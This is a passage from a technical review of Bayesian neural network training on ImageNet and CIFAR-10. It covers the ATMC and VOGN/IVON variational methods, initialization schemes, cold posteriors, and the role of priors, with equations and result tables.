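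The ATMC sampler ran for 1,000 epochs on ImageNet, while SGD converged in 90, and an epoch took about the same time for both. ATMC needed 240 epochs just to match the accuracy of SGD with batch normalisation. SGD could have trained 11 separate networks in the same 1,000 epochs.Heek and Kalchbrenner did not compare ATMC with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starts, though this would have been a fairer comparison than a single network. Prediction also takes more computation with ATMC. One network was recorded every 20 epochs after epoch 150, so each new image has to pass through all of the roughly 42 networks in the full average.

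These figures also came from a nonstandard posterior. Wenzel and colleagues learned from Heek and Kalchbrenner that the method had counted the data five times, which corresponds to $T = 1/5$. The 2019 paper does not mention this. The stated reason was that augmentation shows the network many versions of each image, though this justifies the factor of five only approximately. Heek and Kalchbrenner published no run with each image counted once, so their 77.5 per cent shows that sampling can compete with SGD on ImageNet at $T = 1/5$, but not how it performs at $T = 1$.

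## Variational training methods that reached ImageNet accuracy

Variational inference reached ImageNet in 2019, the same year as Heek and Kalchbrenner's sampler, in a run that also counted every training image five times. In 2024, another variational method slightly beat SGD on ImageNet while counting each image once. Both methods fit a mean-field Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight. Both depend on keeping that Gaussian narrow, and they differ mainly in how they do it.

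### Why direct optimisation stalls

Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies ordinary gradient descent to the variational objective. At each step it draws weights $w = \mu + \sigma r$, where $r$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss at $w$. Without the KL term, the gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $g$ and the gradient with respect to $\sigma$ is $g\,r$.

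The slope for $\sigma$ is very noisy. Take one weight whose loss is a parabola, $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,(w - w^*)^2$, with curvature $c$ and its lowest point at $w^*$. Then

$$g\,r = c\,(\mu - w^*)\,r + c\,\sigma r^2.$$

The first term averages to zero and the second to $c\sigma$, which is the useful signal. With $c = 1$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and a mean 0.1 away from the lowest point, the signal is 0.01 and the random error is typically 0.1. Small batches add more noise, and the method learns twice as many numbers as standard training.

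In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) compared Bayes by Backprop with Adam, a relative of SGD that gives each weight its own step size. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on CIFAR-10. Bayes by Backprop reached 64.61 per cent accuracy after 800 epochs, and Adam reached 67.67 per cent after 210. The Bayesian run took about two and a half hours and the Adam run 24 minutes, although Adam had the advantage of four parallel processes. The team could not train any of their larger networks with Bayes by Backprop.

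The KL term can also cause training to collapse. With a prior variance of 1, a weight with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.01$ adds about 4.1 to the KL term, so a million such weights add 4.1 million. A classifier that gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10 per cent has a total classification loss of only $50{,}000 \times \log 10 \approx 115{,}000$ on the training set. The objective can therefore improve if every weight widens back to the prior and the network ignores the images. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (Rossi, Michiardi and Filippone, 2019) describes this collapse as the systematic outcome for convolutional networks without a sensible starting point.

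A good initialization makes a large difference on small networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, used Bayes by Backprop at $T = 1$ to train a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, starting from the narrow distribution they had chosen for their own method. The network reached 91.09 per cent accuracy, against 91.86 per cent with SGD. They still considered Bayes by Backprop too difficult to apply to larger problems.

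### How VOGN works

Osawa and colleagues scaled up Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN), a method Khan and colleagues proposed in 2018. VOGN estimates how sharply the loss curves along each weight and calculates $\sigma$ from that, instead of learning $\sigma$ by following its noisy gradient. If a small change in a weight would raise the loss a lot, the weight gets a small $\sigma$.

Let $N$ be the number of training images that the formulas assume and $a$ the prior variance. Without momentum and damping, and with a KL weight of 1, one step of VOGN goes as follows:

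1. Draw weights $w = \mu + \sigma r$.
2. For each image $i$ in a batch of $M$, compute the gradient $g_i$ of that image's loss at $w$.
3. Compute the average gradient $\hat{g} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i$ and the average squared gradient $\hat{h} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i^2$.
4. Update a running average of the squared gradients, $s \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,s + \beta\,\hat{h}$.
5. Move the mean, $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\dfrac{\hat{g} + \tilde{\delta}\mu}{s + \tilde{\delta}}$, where $\tilde{\delta} = \dfrac{1}{Na}$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
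6. Set the variance, $\sigma^2 = \dfrac{1}{N(s + \tilde{\delta})}$.

By the last line, the inverse of the variance is $Ns + 1/a$, where the data contribute $Ns$ and the prior contributes $1/a$. If the data do not constrain a weight at all, $s$ is zero and the weight keeps its prior variance.

Adam also keeps a running average of squared gradients, but it averages over the batch before squaring, whereas VOGN squares each image's gradient first. If two images have gradients of $+1$ and $-1$ for some weight, Adam's quantity is $0^2 = 0$, even though the loss on each image depends on that weight, and VOGN's is $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$. Squaring each image's gradient (a Gauss-Newton approximation) gives a better estimate of curvature, but standard software returns only the batch average. Recovering the individual gradients made VOGN two to five times slower than Adam in most of the team's experiments.

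The similarity to Adam let Osawa and colleagues reuse Adam's momentum, learning-rate schedule and starting weights. For ImageNet, they split batches of 4,096 images over 128 graphics processors. Each processor drew its own weights, so every step averaged over 128 draws, which removed much of the sampling noise. With two draws per processor, training converged in fewer epochs and produced a better final network, but took about one and a half times as much computation. A third draw brought little further improvement.

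### The adjustments in VOGN

VOGN sets the starting variance from the data. Before training, it computes the squared gradients on the first batch and uses their average as the initial $s$. The means start at the same random values as an ordinary network's weights.

A second technique changes the KL weight $\lambda$ during training. The update in step 4 becomes $s \leftarrow (1 - \lambda\beta)\,s + \beta\,\hat{h}$, which settles at $\hat{h}/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, $s$ approaches ten times its usual value, which makes the standard deviation about three times smaller. Osawa and colleagues found that small values of $\lambda$ stabilised training and that they could then raise it slowly to 1. They did this for LeNet-5, starting at 0.1, and for AlexNet, an eight-layer network, starting at 0.05 or 0.5. They kept $\lambda$ at 1 for the ResNet-18 networks, including the one for ImageNet.

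The ImageNet run was still tempered, because the team also changed the data count. Training on cropped and flipped images had given slightly worse accuracy than they expected and had affected calibration. They reasoned that augmentation enlarges the dataset, so they replaced the true count $n$ with $N = \rho n$. For CIFAR-10 they counted five crop positions (four corners and the centre) and two orientations, which gives $\rho = 10$. For ImageNet, where each crop covers more of the image, they used $\rho = 5$. Whether augmentation justifies the larger count depends on how the likelihood is defined.

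Setting $\rho = 5$ is equivalent to using a KL weight of 1/5 or a tempered likelihood at $T = 1/5$, as with Heek and Kalchbrenner's fivefold count. The paper lists a tempering parameter of 1 for this run, so readers could easily mistake it for standard Bayesian inference.

The factor also narrows the distribution directly. Suppose $s + \tilde{\delta} = 0.001$ for some weight. With ImageNet's true count of 1.28 million, its standard deviation is

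$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1{,}280{,}000 \times 0.001}} \approx 0.028.$$

With five times the count, it is $1/\sqrt{6{,}400} = 0.0125$, so each draw of the weights during training contains less than half as much noise.

Osawa and colleagues report that the exact value of $\rho$ matters little if its order of magnitude is right and the prior variance is also tuned. For ImageNet they chose a prior variance of 0.0075, compared with 1 in Wenzel and colleagues' main image experiment. Raising the variance from 0.00075 to 0.0075 improved accuracy on new images but widened the gap between training and validation accuracy from 2.29 to 6.38 percentage points. With the wider prior, VOGN behaved more like an ordinary optimiser and overfit more.

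Damping narrows the distribution further. VOGN adds a constant $\gamma$ to $s + \tilde{\delta}$, both when it moves the mean and when it sets the variance, to keep the steps and the noise from becoming too large. On ImageNet $\gamma$ was only 0.0001, but it is multiplied by a count of 6.4 million, so it adds about 641 to the inverse variance of every weight, while the prior adds 133. A weight that the data don't affect should keep the prior's standard deviation of 0.087, but damping limits it to 0.036. Bayes' rule has no corresponding term. Damping limits the spread of each weight as a much narrower prior would, but doesn't change the prior's pull on the mean.

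VOGN kept batch normalisation, which Heek and Kalchbrenner had to remove for their sampler. It used single values instead of distributions for the batch normalisation layers' scale and shift parameters, and applied no weight decay to them. This worked, although Noisy Adam, an earlier mean-field method, had been unstable with batch normalisation.

To tune these settings, the researchers first turned sampling off. This deterministic version, online Gauss-Newton (OGN), computes gradients at $\mu$. They adjusted the learning rate and related settings until OGN was competitive with Adam and SGD, then turned sampling on and tuned the prior, the KL weight and the number of draws.

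### VOGN's results

The ImageNet network was a ResNet-18. The comparison included Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during both training and prediction and averages several predictions. It also included Noisy K-FAC, a variational method that allows some correlation between the weights of a layer. Noisy K-FAC used the same factor of 5.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Epochs | Seconds per epoch |
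|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 67.79% | 1.38 | 0.067 | 90 | 44 |
| Adam | 66.39% | 1.44 | 0.064 | 90 | 44 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 65.64% | 1.43 | 0.012 | 90 | 46 |
| OGN (no sampling) | 65.76% | 1.60 | 0.128 | 90 | 63 |
| VOGN | 67.38% | 1.37 | 0.029 | 90 | 76 |
| Noisy K-FAC | 66.44% | 1.44 | 0.080 | 60 | 179 |

VOGN came within half a percentage point of SGD's accuracy, with nearly the same negative log-likelihood and less than half the expected calibration error. Training took about 1.9 hours, compared with 1.1 for SGD. VOGN averaged its predictions over ten samples of the weights, and using a hundred samples improved them further. Dropout had the lowest expected calibration error, but only after what the team called excessive tuning of the dropout rate, and its accuracy was two points below SGD's.

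Sampling the weights during training seems to have reduced overfitting a good deal. VOGN, which does this, scored 74 per cent on its training images and 67 per cent on new ones. OGN, which uses nearly the same updates without sampling, scored 85 and 66 per cent. The noise in VOGN's weights made the training set harder to memorise. The two methods' regularisation settings also differed, so sampling may not account for the whole difference.

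VOGN compares less favourably on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18 it reached 84.27 per cent, behind Adam's 86.00 per cent, though it had a lower NLL (0.477 against 0.55) and half the ECE. Adam was also a weak baseline, since Shen and colleagues later trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 94.03 per cent with SGD, though they used a different recipe. The claim that VOGN matches standard training therefore rests mainly on ImageNet.

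### IVON's cheaper estimate of curvature

Shen and colleagues set out to remove VOGN's extra cost and its damping. Their method, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), keeps the same overall structure but estimates the curvature from the batch gradient alone:

$$\hat{h} = \hat{g}\,\frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\hat{g}\,r}{\sigma}.$$

This is the noisy slope from Bayes by Backprop divided by $\sigma$. For the parabola above, it equals $c\,(\mu - w^*)\,r/\sigma + c\,r^2$, which averages to the true curvature $c$. The curve is sharp when a small change in the weight changes the gradient a lot, and estimating this sharpness takes only one multiplication per weight.

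IVON handles the noise with a running average $h$, which keeps a fraction $\beta_2$ of its old value at each step. On ImageNet, $\beta_2$ was 0.999995, so $h$ averages over roughly 200,000 steps. Bayes by Backprop, in contrast, changes $\sigma$ in response to every noisy gradient.

A single estimate can also be negative. With $c = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, a mean 1 above the lowest point and a draw of $r = -0.5$, the estimate is $-5 + 0.25 = -4.75$. Enough of these would make the variance negative, which is meaningless. IVON therefore adds a correction that Lin and colleagues published in 2020:

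$$h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\,\hat{h} + \frac{(1-\beta_2)^2\,(h - \hat{h})^2}{2\,(h + \delta)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay. To see why the correction works, write $x = (1-\beta_2)(\hat{h} - h)/(h + \delta)$. The update multiplies $h + \delta$ by

$$1 + x + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 + x)^2 + 1\right],$$

which is never less than one half. The quantity $h + \delta$ can at most halve in one step and can never reach zero, however negative the estimate.

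The remaining updates are

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{g} + \delta\mu}{h + \delta}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,(h + \delta)}},$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the gradient with momentum. The prior enters only through $\delta$, which Shen and colleagues set to a value that works for SGD. On ImageNet that was 0.00005. Multiplied by 1,281,167 images, it gives an inverse prior variance of 64, or a prior variance of about 0.016. IVON thus takes its prior from the weight decay of standard training.

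IVON's estimate takes less computation than VOGN's per-image squares, with no loss of accuracy. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, IVON reached 92.64 per cent accuracy and VOGN reached 92.37 per cent. Squaring the batch's average gradient, as Adam does, gave only 88.81 per cent. Training took 0.38 hours with IVON, SGD or AdamW (a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately), and 0.68 hours with VOGN.

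### IVON's results

Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 200 epochs with each method. Each method took about 30 hours on eight GPUs. In the table, "IVON, mean only" uses $\mu$ as the weights of a single network, and "IVON, average" averages the predictions from 64 draws of the weights.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.16% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.63% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
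| IVON, mean only | 77.30% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average | 77.46% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

IVON's accuracy is 0.83 points higher than SGD's. The mean alone accounts for 0.67 points of that lead, and Bayesian averaging adds the other 0.16, though its main benefit is better calibration. Shen and colleagues suggest that noise in the weights steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. The lead is not very large compared with chance variation, since SGD's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 points between runs. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that AdamW might have done better with a different stabilising constant.

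IVON's accuracy is practically the same as the 77.5 per cent that Heek and Kalchbrenner's sampler reached with a 50-layer network, and IVON took a fifth of the epochs. More importantly for the temperature question, IVON kept the data count at 1,281,167, with no factor for augmentation, and used a KL weight of 1, so the formulas describe standard Bayesian inference at $T = 1$.

The same holds for all three variational methods in the ResNet-20 comparison on CIFAR-10. VOGN used IVON's settings, while Bayes by Backprop started from the same distribution as IVON but had its own learning rate.

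| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| SGD | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| VOGN | 92.37% | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.008 |

VOGN beat SGD here without overcounting the data by the factor of 10 that Osawa and colleagues had used on this dataset, so overcounting is evidently not essential to VOGN, at least on a small network with a well-chosen start. Five SGD networks averaged reached 93.57 per cent, still better than a single IVON run, and five IVON runs averaged reached 94.37 per cent.

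Shen and colleagues report an exception to their claim that IVON improves on the other optimisers for all datasets and all measures. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a ResNet-20 trained with SGD reached 51.08 per cent accuracy with an ECE of 0.020, while IVON reached 50.85 per cent with an ECE of 0.060. The network has only 272,000 weights and probably underfits this dataset, so extra noise would not help it. IVON was ahead with larger networks on the same dataset.

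### What keeps IVON's distribution narrow

With no data-count factor and no damping, the adjustments left on ImageNet are the prior variance borrowed from weight decay, a change of normalisation layers, slow averaging of the curvature, and the starting value of $h$. (The paper also recommends clipping each weight's update, but only for transformers, and the ImageNet run did not use it.)

IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, so its ImageNet network used filter response normalisation, which rescales the signals for each image without using the rest of the batch. Shen and colleagues leave the reason for IVON's problem with batch normalisation to future research. VOGN, by contrast, trained faster and better with batch normalisation.

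The starting value $h_0$ is crucial. It sets the initial width of the distribution, $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{n(h_0 + \delta)}$. Shen and colleagues varied $h_0$ for the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the second column below follows from their settings.

| $h_0$ | Initial $\sigma$ | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.89% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.002 | 0.095 | 43.95% | 1.492 | 0.050 |
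| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.74% | 0.448 | 0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 91.72% | 0.278 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.71% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.34% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

The prior's standard deviation in this experiment is 0.32. The best starting distribution is 50 times narrower than the prior. When the starting distribution is only two and a half times narrower, the network learns nothing from the images. Its NLL equals $\log 10$, which means it gives every class a probability of 10 per cent.

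IVON averages its curvature estimates so slowly that the initial value $h_0$ still affects the result at the end of training. These runs had 200,000 steps with $\beta_2 = 0.99999$, so a fraction $0.99999^{200{,}000} \approx 0.135$ of the initial value remains at the end. With $h_0 = 0.5$, that leaves 0.068. A weight whose measured curvature averages zero should return to the prior's standard deviation of 0.32, but it finishes at about 0.017. The initial value therefore has some of the same effect as the damping it replaced.

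It also seems to keep IVON from reaching the best solution of its own objective. A weight with a standard deviation of 0.017 adds at least 2.4 to the KL term, or about 650,000 for the whole network. Perfect predictions on the training set would raise the log-likelihood term by only 115,000 compared with guessing. By this rough calculation, a distribution that ignored the images would have a better ELBO than the one IVON finds. The failed run with $h_0 = 0.001$ ended with that kind of solution.

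IVON's results therefore show that an algorithm can start with a narrow distribution, widen it slowly and stop at one that predicts well, without changing the temperature in its formulas. They do not show that the best mean-field approximation at $T = 1$ predicts well. How well mean-field distributions can represent the true posterior is a separate theoretical question.

The direct evidence on whether IVON's distribution resembles the posterior is mixed. An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition in which the organisers compared each entry's predictions with those of a long HMC run. The winning entry, a mixture of several IVON solutions, chose the same class as HMC for 78.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, which is not especially close agreement. The second and third entries matched HMC on 77.8 and 77.3 per cent. In a one-dimensional regression in *VIKING* (2025), IVON fitted the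 data well, but its samples did not usefully indicate where the model should be uncertain.

A wider distribution may be more faithful but less accurate. In a separate ImageNet experiment, Shen and colleagues set $h_0$ to 0.008 instead of 0.05 so that IVON's variances could predict the loss on unseen images during training. The network reached about 75 per cent accuracy, level with AdamW's 74.7 per cent. The lower $h_0$ may not be why IVON lost its lead over AdamW, because the network also trained for only 100 epochs.

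### Starting from regression or from trained weights

In 2019, Rossi and colleagues proposed a different way to choose the starting point for training. Their method treats each layer as a linear regression, for which Bayes' rule has an exact solution. It fits this regression from the layer's inputs to the labels on a batch of images, and uses the result to set the initial means and variances of the layer's weights. It then draws weights from this distribution, passes the images through the layer and repeats this for the next layer. In convolutional layers, the inputs are small patches of the image.

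Class labels must first be converted because regression requires continuous targets. The method labels the correct class 1 and the others 0, adds 0.01 to each label, and turns the result into a target on a logarithmic scale with its own noise level. The correct class gets a target of about $-0.33$ with a variance of 0.69, and every other class gets about $-6.9$ with a variance of 4.6. Applying softmax to these targets gives the correct class a high probability.

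The regression's exact posterior has correlated weights, which a mean-field Gaussian cannot represent. Rossi and colleagues keep the posterior's means and set each variance to the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. This makes the variances too small when weights are strongly correlated. Copying the posterior's variances instead would make the starting distribution wider.

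On CIFAR-10 with LeNet-5, three of the six starting schemes compared never converged. One started from the prior itself, and the other two set every mean to zero and scaled the variances to layer size. Two schemes with orthogonal weight matrices as their means reached about 62 per cent accuracy, and the regression method reached 65 per cent. These accuracies are low, but they fit the pattern seen with IVON, in which the starting distribution determines whether variational training learns anything.

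Initialisation was not enough for larger networks. With AlexNet, Rossi and colleagues found that the KL term dominated the objective completely, so they also optimised the prior variances. For VGG16, a deeper convolutional network, they phased the KL term in according to

$$\lambda = \frac{0.1}{1 + e^{-0.002\,(t - 25{,}000)}},$$

where $t$ counts the training steps. The weight starts near zero, reaches 0.05 after 25,000 steps and never exceeds 0.1. This final objective counts the data at least ten times, so the competitive CIFAR-10 results they report for VGG16 came from a tempered likelihood as well as a better start.

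For very large networks, it is simpler to start from pretrained weights. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, did this for a ResNet-101 with 43 million weights and a vision transformer with 305 million, because training them from scratch is very difficult. Kim used the pretrained weights as the mean of the prior, so the KL term pulls the network towards a solution that already works instead of towards zero.

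With this prior, even optimising the ELBO directly became workable. On a dataset of pet photographs, the transformer's error rate was 7.91 per cent with a direct variational method much like Bayes by Backprop, and 8.14 per cent with standard training. Kim's method, which matches the slope of the log posterior instead of maximising the ELBO, reached 7.75 per cent. All four image datasets were much smaller than ImageNet. The approach also changes the Bayesian model, since the prior now contains what the network learned in earlier training.

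### Later work with IVON

Gradient noise might still be holding variational training back. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025), in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, tried to reduce it with a new version of IVON. The new version borrows an idea from SVRG, a method that occasionally computes the gradient on the full dataset at some reference weights $w_{\text{ref}}$. Each later batch then uses

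$$g_{\text{batch}}(w) - g_{\text{batch}}(w_{\text{ref}}) + g_{\text{full}}(w_{\text{ref}}).$$

If a batch gives an unusually large gradient at both sets of weights, the subtraction removes most of the excess. Daheim and colleagues extended the correction to IVON's curvature estimates, which sped up training on simple convex problems. Although gradient noise contributed to the failure of Bayes by Backprop, reducing it further has not yet produced an effective saving in IVON's running time on deep networks.

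IVON needs only slightly more compute per step than Adam, and Shen and colleagues say good results are often very easy to obtain. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) puts the sampling overhead at about 1 per cent but warns that some of IVON's settings need careful configuration. The CIFAR-10 results support the warning, since reducing $h_0$ alone from 0.05 to 0.002 cut the average accuracy from 92 to 44 per cent.

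## The view that the prior is at fault

Nearly all the networks discussed so far have the same kind of prior, an independent Gaussian with mean zero on every weight. This prior favours no sign and no pattern among the weights. But each draw of the weights defines a complete classifier, so a prior on weights is also a prior on functions, and the Gaussian may strongly favour some functions over others. Wenzel and colleagues proposed that the usual priors are "inadequate, unintentionally informative", and that their influence grows as networks get deeper and larger.

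### What random networks predict

To see which functions the Gaussian prior implies, Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for ResNet-20 from it and used the untrained networks to classify the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network gave most of its probability to the same few classes, whatever the image. Averaged over 100 draws, the predictions were close to uniform. The prior therefore favours no class strongly on average, but it gives high probability to networks that make similar predictions for very different images, such as a cat and a lorry. Scaling each layer's variance to its size, as standard initialisation does, gave similar results.

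The last layer shows how this can happen. Leaving out the bias, its logit for class $k$ is $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ holds the features that the earlier layers compute. If the weights $w_k$ are independent with variance $a$, then for two images

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(z_k(x), z_k(x')\right) = a\,\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x').$$

Features in a network like this one are never negative, so the feature vectors of different images tend to point in similar directions. If the cosine of the angle between two images' feature vectors is 0.95, a class's logits on those images have a correlation of 0.95, and the class with the highest logit on one image will usually have the highest on the other.

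Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, found the same concentration on single classes with LeNet-5 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one-dimensional regression, they also found that random networks flatten towards horizontal lines as depth grows from two layers to eight.

These draws suggest that the Gaussian prior is a poor statement of anyone's beliefs about photographs. It is less clear whether this flaw harms the posterior, because the 50,000 labels lower the posterior probability of any network that ignores the images. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) compared the confidence of ResNet-20 networks drawn from the prior with that of networks drawn from the posterior. Widening the prior made the prior networks more confident, but the posterior networks at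 $T = 1$ had low confidence at every prior width. With a cold posterior, the prior networks could have the lowest possible confidence, about 10 per cent, while the posterior networks reached 99 per cent. At least for confidence, the behaviour of prior draws does not reliably predict the behaviour of the posterior.

Wenzel and colleagues also varied the prior directly. They tried variances from 0.001 to 10, and the best temperature was well below 1 every time. At 0.001, predictions were poor at all temperatures. This range includes the variance of about 0.005 that their SGD baseline's weight decay implies, so the difference in regularisation between the two networks is unlikely to explain the effect. (Long HMC runs are also fairly insensitive to the prior's scale.)

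Wenzel and colleagues ran two further experiments to check whether the prior was too strong. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, adding layers or widening them lowered the best temperature, as the hypothesis predicts. The other experiment reduced the number of training examples, $n$. The posterior energy contains the log prior once and a likelihood term for each example, so a bad prior should do most harm when $n$ is small. On IMDB, the predictions at $T = 1$ did deteriorate quickly. On CIFAR-10 they held up well, while the NLL of SGD, which minimises the same energy, became much worse. Wenzel and colleagues called these results inconclusive. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* gives the hypothesis more support. According to Marek and colleagues, the cold posterior effect in its experiments was stronger on smaller subsets of the data.

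### Priors modelled on trained weights

If changing the Gaussian's width does not help, its shape might be wrong. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin and colleagues looked for a better shape in the weights of networks that already work. They trained several networks with SGD and no weight decay, so that no prior could influence those weights.

In a fully connected network and a small convolutional one, both trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with most close to zero and a few very large. A Laplace distribution fitted the tails reasonably well. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers had somewhat heavy tails and the later ones were nearly Gaussian. A filter that responds to one small part of its input would produce heavy tails, because its weights would be large for that part and small elsewhere.

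A Laplace prior penalizes such weights less than a Gaussian prior does. For a weight ten standard deviations from zero, the penalty in the energy is $10^2/2 = 50$ under the Gaussian prior and $10\sqrt{2} \approx 14$ under the Laplace prior. A Student-t prior penalizes such weights even less.

Convolutional filters also had spatial structure. Each one is a grid of three by three weights, and neighbouring weights tended to take similar values, especially in the later layers of the ResNet. Fortuin and colleagues built this into a Gaussian prior in which two weights of the same filter, at distance $d$ on the grid, have covariance

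$$\sigma^2 e^{-d/\ell}, \qquad \sigma = \ell = 1.$$

Adjacent weights then have a correlation of 0.37, and weights in opposite corners one of 0.06. Different filters remain independent.

The team sampled each posterior with a method similar to the one Wenzel and colleagues used, and kept 250 networks from each of five chains. The FashionMNIST dataset contains small pictures of clothing. The table compares each new prior with the independent Gaussian on test error and NLL.

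| Network and data | Prior | Predictions | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Heavy-tailed | Better | Gone or reversed |
| Small convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Heavy-tailed | Mostly worse | Gone |
| Small convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Correlated | Slightly better | Largely unchanged |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Heavy-tailed | Worse | Reduced |
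| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Correlated | Better, mainly at low temperatures | Larger |

The results for fully connected networks are good evidence for the view that the prior is at fault. Heavy-tailed priors improved predictions at $T = 1$, and neither lower nor higher temperatures did better. Calibration improved on FashionMNIST but got worse on MNIST.

In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors removed the cold posterior effect without improving performance at $T = 1$, where all the priors did about equally well. Cooling improved the results with Gaussian priors but worsened them with heavy-tailed ones, which is why the best temperature for the heavy-tailed priors rose to 1. A weaker cold posterior effect is therefore not enough to show that a prior is better.

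The results for the correlated prior are harder to reconcile with this view. That prior made the ResNet more accurate, so it seems to be a better prior, but it also increased the advantage of low temperatures. If the independent Gaussian prior were the main problem, we would expect a better prior to bring the best temperature closer to 1. In the same study, training without augmentation almost eliminated the ResNet's cold posterior effect. Fortuin and colleagues concluded that a bad prior can cause the effect in fully connected networks, and that their ResNet results are compatible with a fault in the likelihood. They could not rule out that an untried prior would both improve the ResNet and remove the effect.

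The ResNet results are also the least certain. A standard convergence check compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and the result should be at most 1.01. The smaller networks mostly passed, but the ResNets scored between 1.05 and 1.13 on the loss, so their chains had not fully converged.

It isn't obvious that a prior should copy trained weights. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) raises the question of whether a prior should reinforce or counteract the heavy tails that SGD produces. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) gives some theoretical support for heavy tails, reporting that the posterior under such priors converges to the true function at the best rate any method can guarantee. However, its theorems cover likelihoods raised to a power below 1, which means temperatures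 above 1. In practice, the choice of prior may matter little with approximations that need less compute, since Cheng and colleagues found almost no difference between four simple prior families.

### A prior that rewards confidence

Marek and colleagues asked which prior would have the same effect as a low temperature. CIFAR-10 has very few wrong labels, but a network sampled at $T = 1$ with augmentation fits the training images poorly, as if many labels were wrong. In regression, the modeller can set a lower noise level. The usual likelihood for classification has no such setting, so Marek and colleagues used the prior to express that few labels are wrong.

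Their starting point was the Dirichlet distribution, which gives a density to any set of class probabilities $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$:

$$\log p(\hat{y}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha - 1)\log \hat{y}_k + \text{const}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, all predictions are equally likely. With $\alpha$ below 1, the density rises as any class probability approaches zero, so confident predictions get more weight. The prior contains one such term for every training image, but it doesn't use the labels.

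Kapoor and colleagues had already found that training diverges with this prior, and Marek and colleagues showed why. The last layer has a bias for each class, and increasing one bias without limit pushes the other classes' probabilities towards zero and the density towards infinity. The integral over all possible biases is then infinite too, so no posterior exists. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided the problem by using a Gaussian over the logits to approximate the prior and likelihood jointly. This approximation matched a cold posterior, but it also changed the likelihood, and neither the implied prior nor the implied likelihood could match the cold posterior on its own.

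The repair, called DirClip, limits how much the prior can reward a small probability:

$$\log p(\hat{y}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha - 1)\max(\log \hat{y}_k,\, v) + \text{const},$$

where $v$ is a floor such as $-10$. The density now has a maximum, and combining it with an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights gives a valid prior. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 raised ResNet-20's training accuracy from 88 to 99 per cent and its test accuracy from 89 to almost 94 per cent. That nearly equals a cold posterior, with the likelihood left at $T = 1$.

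Sampling this posterior is difficult. Started from random weights, the sampler worked only with $\alpha$ above 0.8. Below that, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the level of guessing. The reason is that the prior rewards confidence in any class. Take $\alpha = 0.5$, $v = -10$ and ten classes, and let "almost certain" mean that every other class has a log-probability of $-10$. One image then contributes:

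| Prediction | Log prior | Log likelihood | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equal | 11.5 | −2.3 | 9.2 |
| Almost certain of a wrong class | 45 | −10 | 35 |
| Almost certain of the right class | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The right answer scores highest, but an undecided network gains a lot by becoming certain of anything. The sampler follows the slope, and the slope can lead to the wrong class. Suppose a network is already almost certain of a wrong class, and ignore the floor. A small step then raises the right class's logit in proportion to $\alpha$ and the wrong class's in proportion to $(K-1)(1-\alpha) - 1$. The right class gains ground only if

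$$\alpha > 1 - \frac{2}{K},$$

which is 0.8 for ten classes, the point at which the experiments failed.

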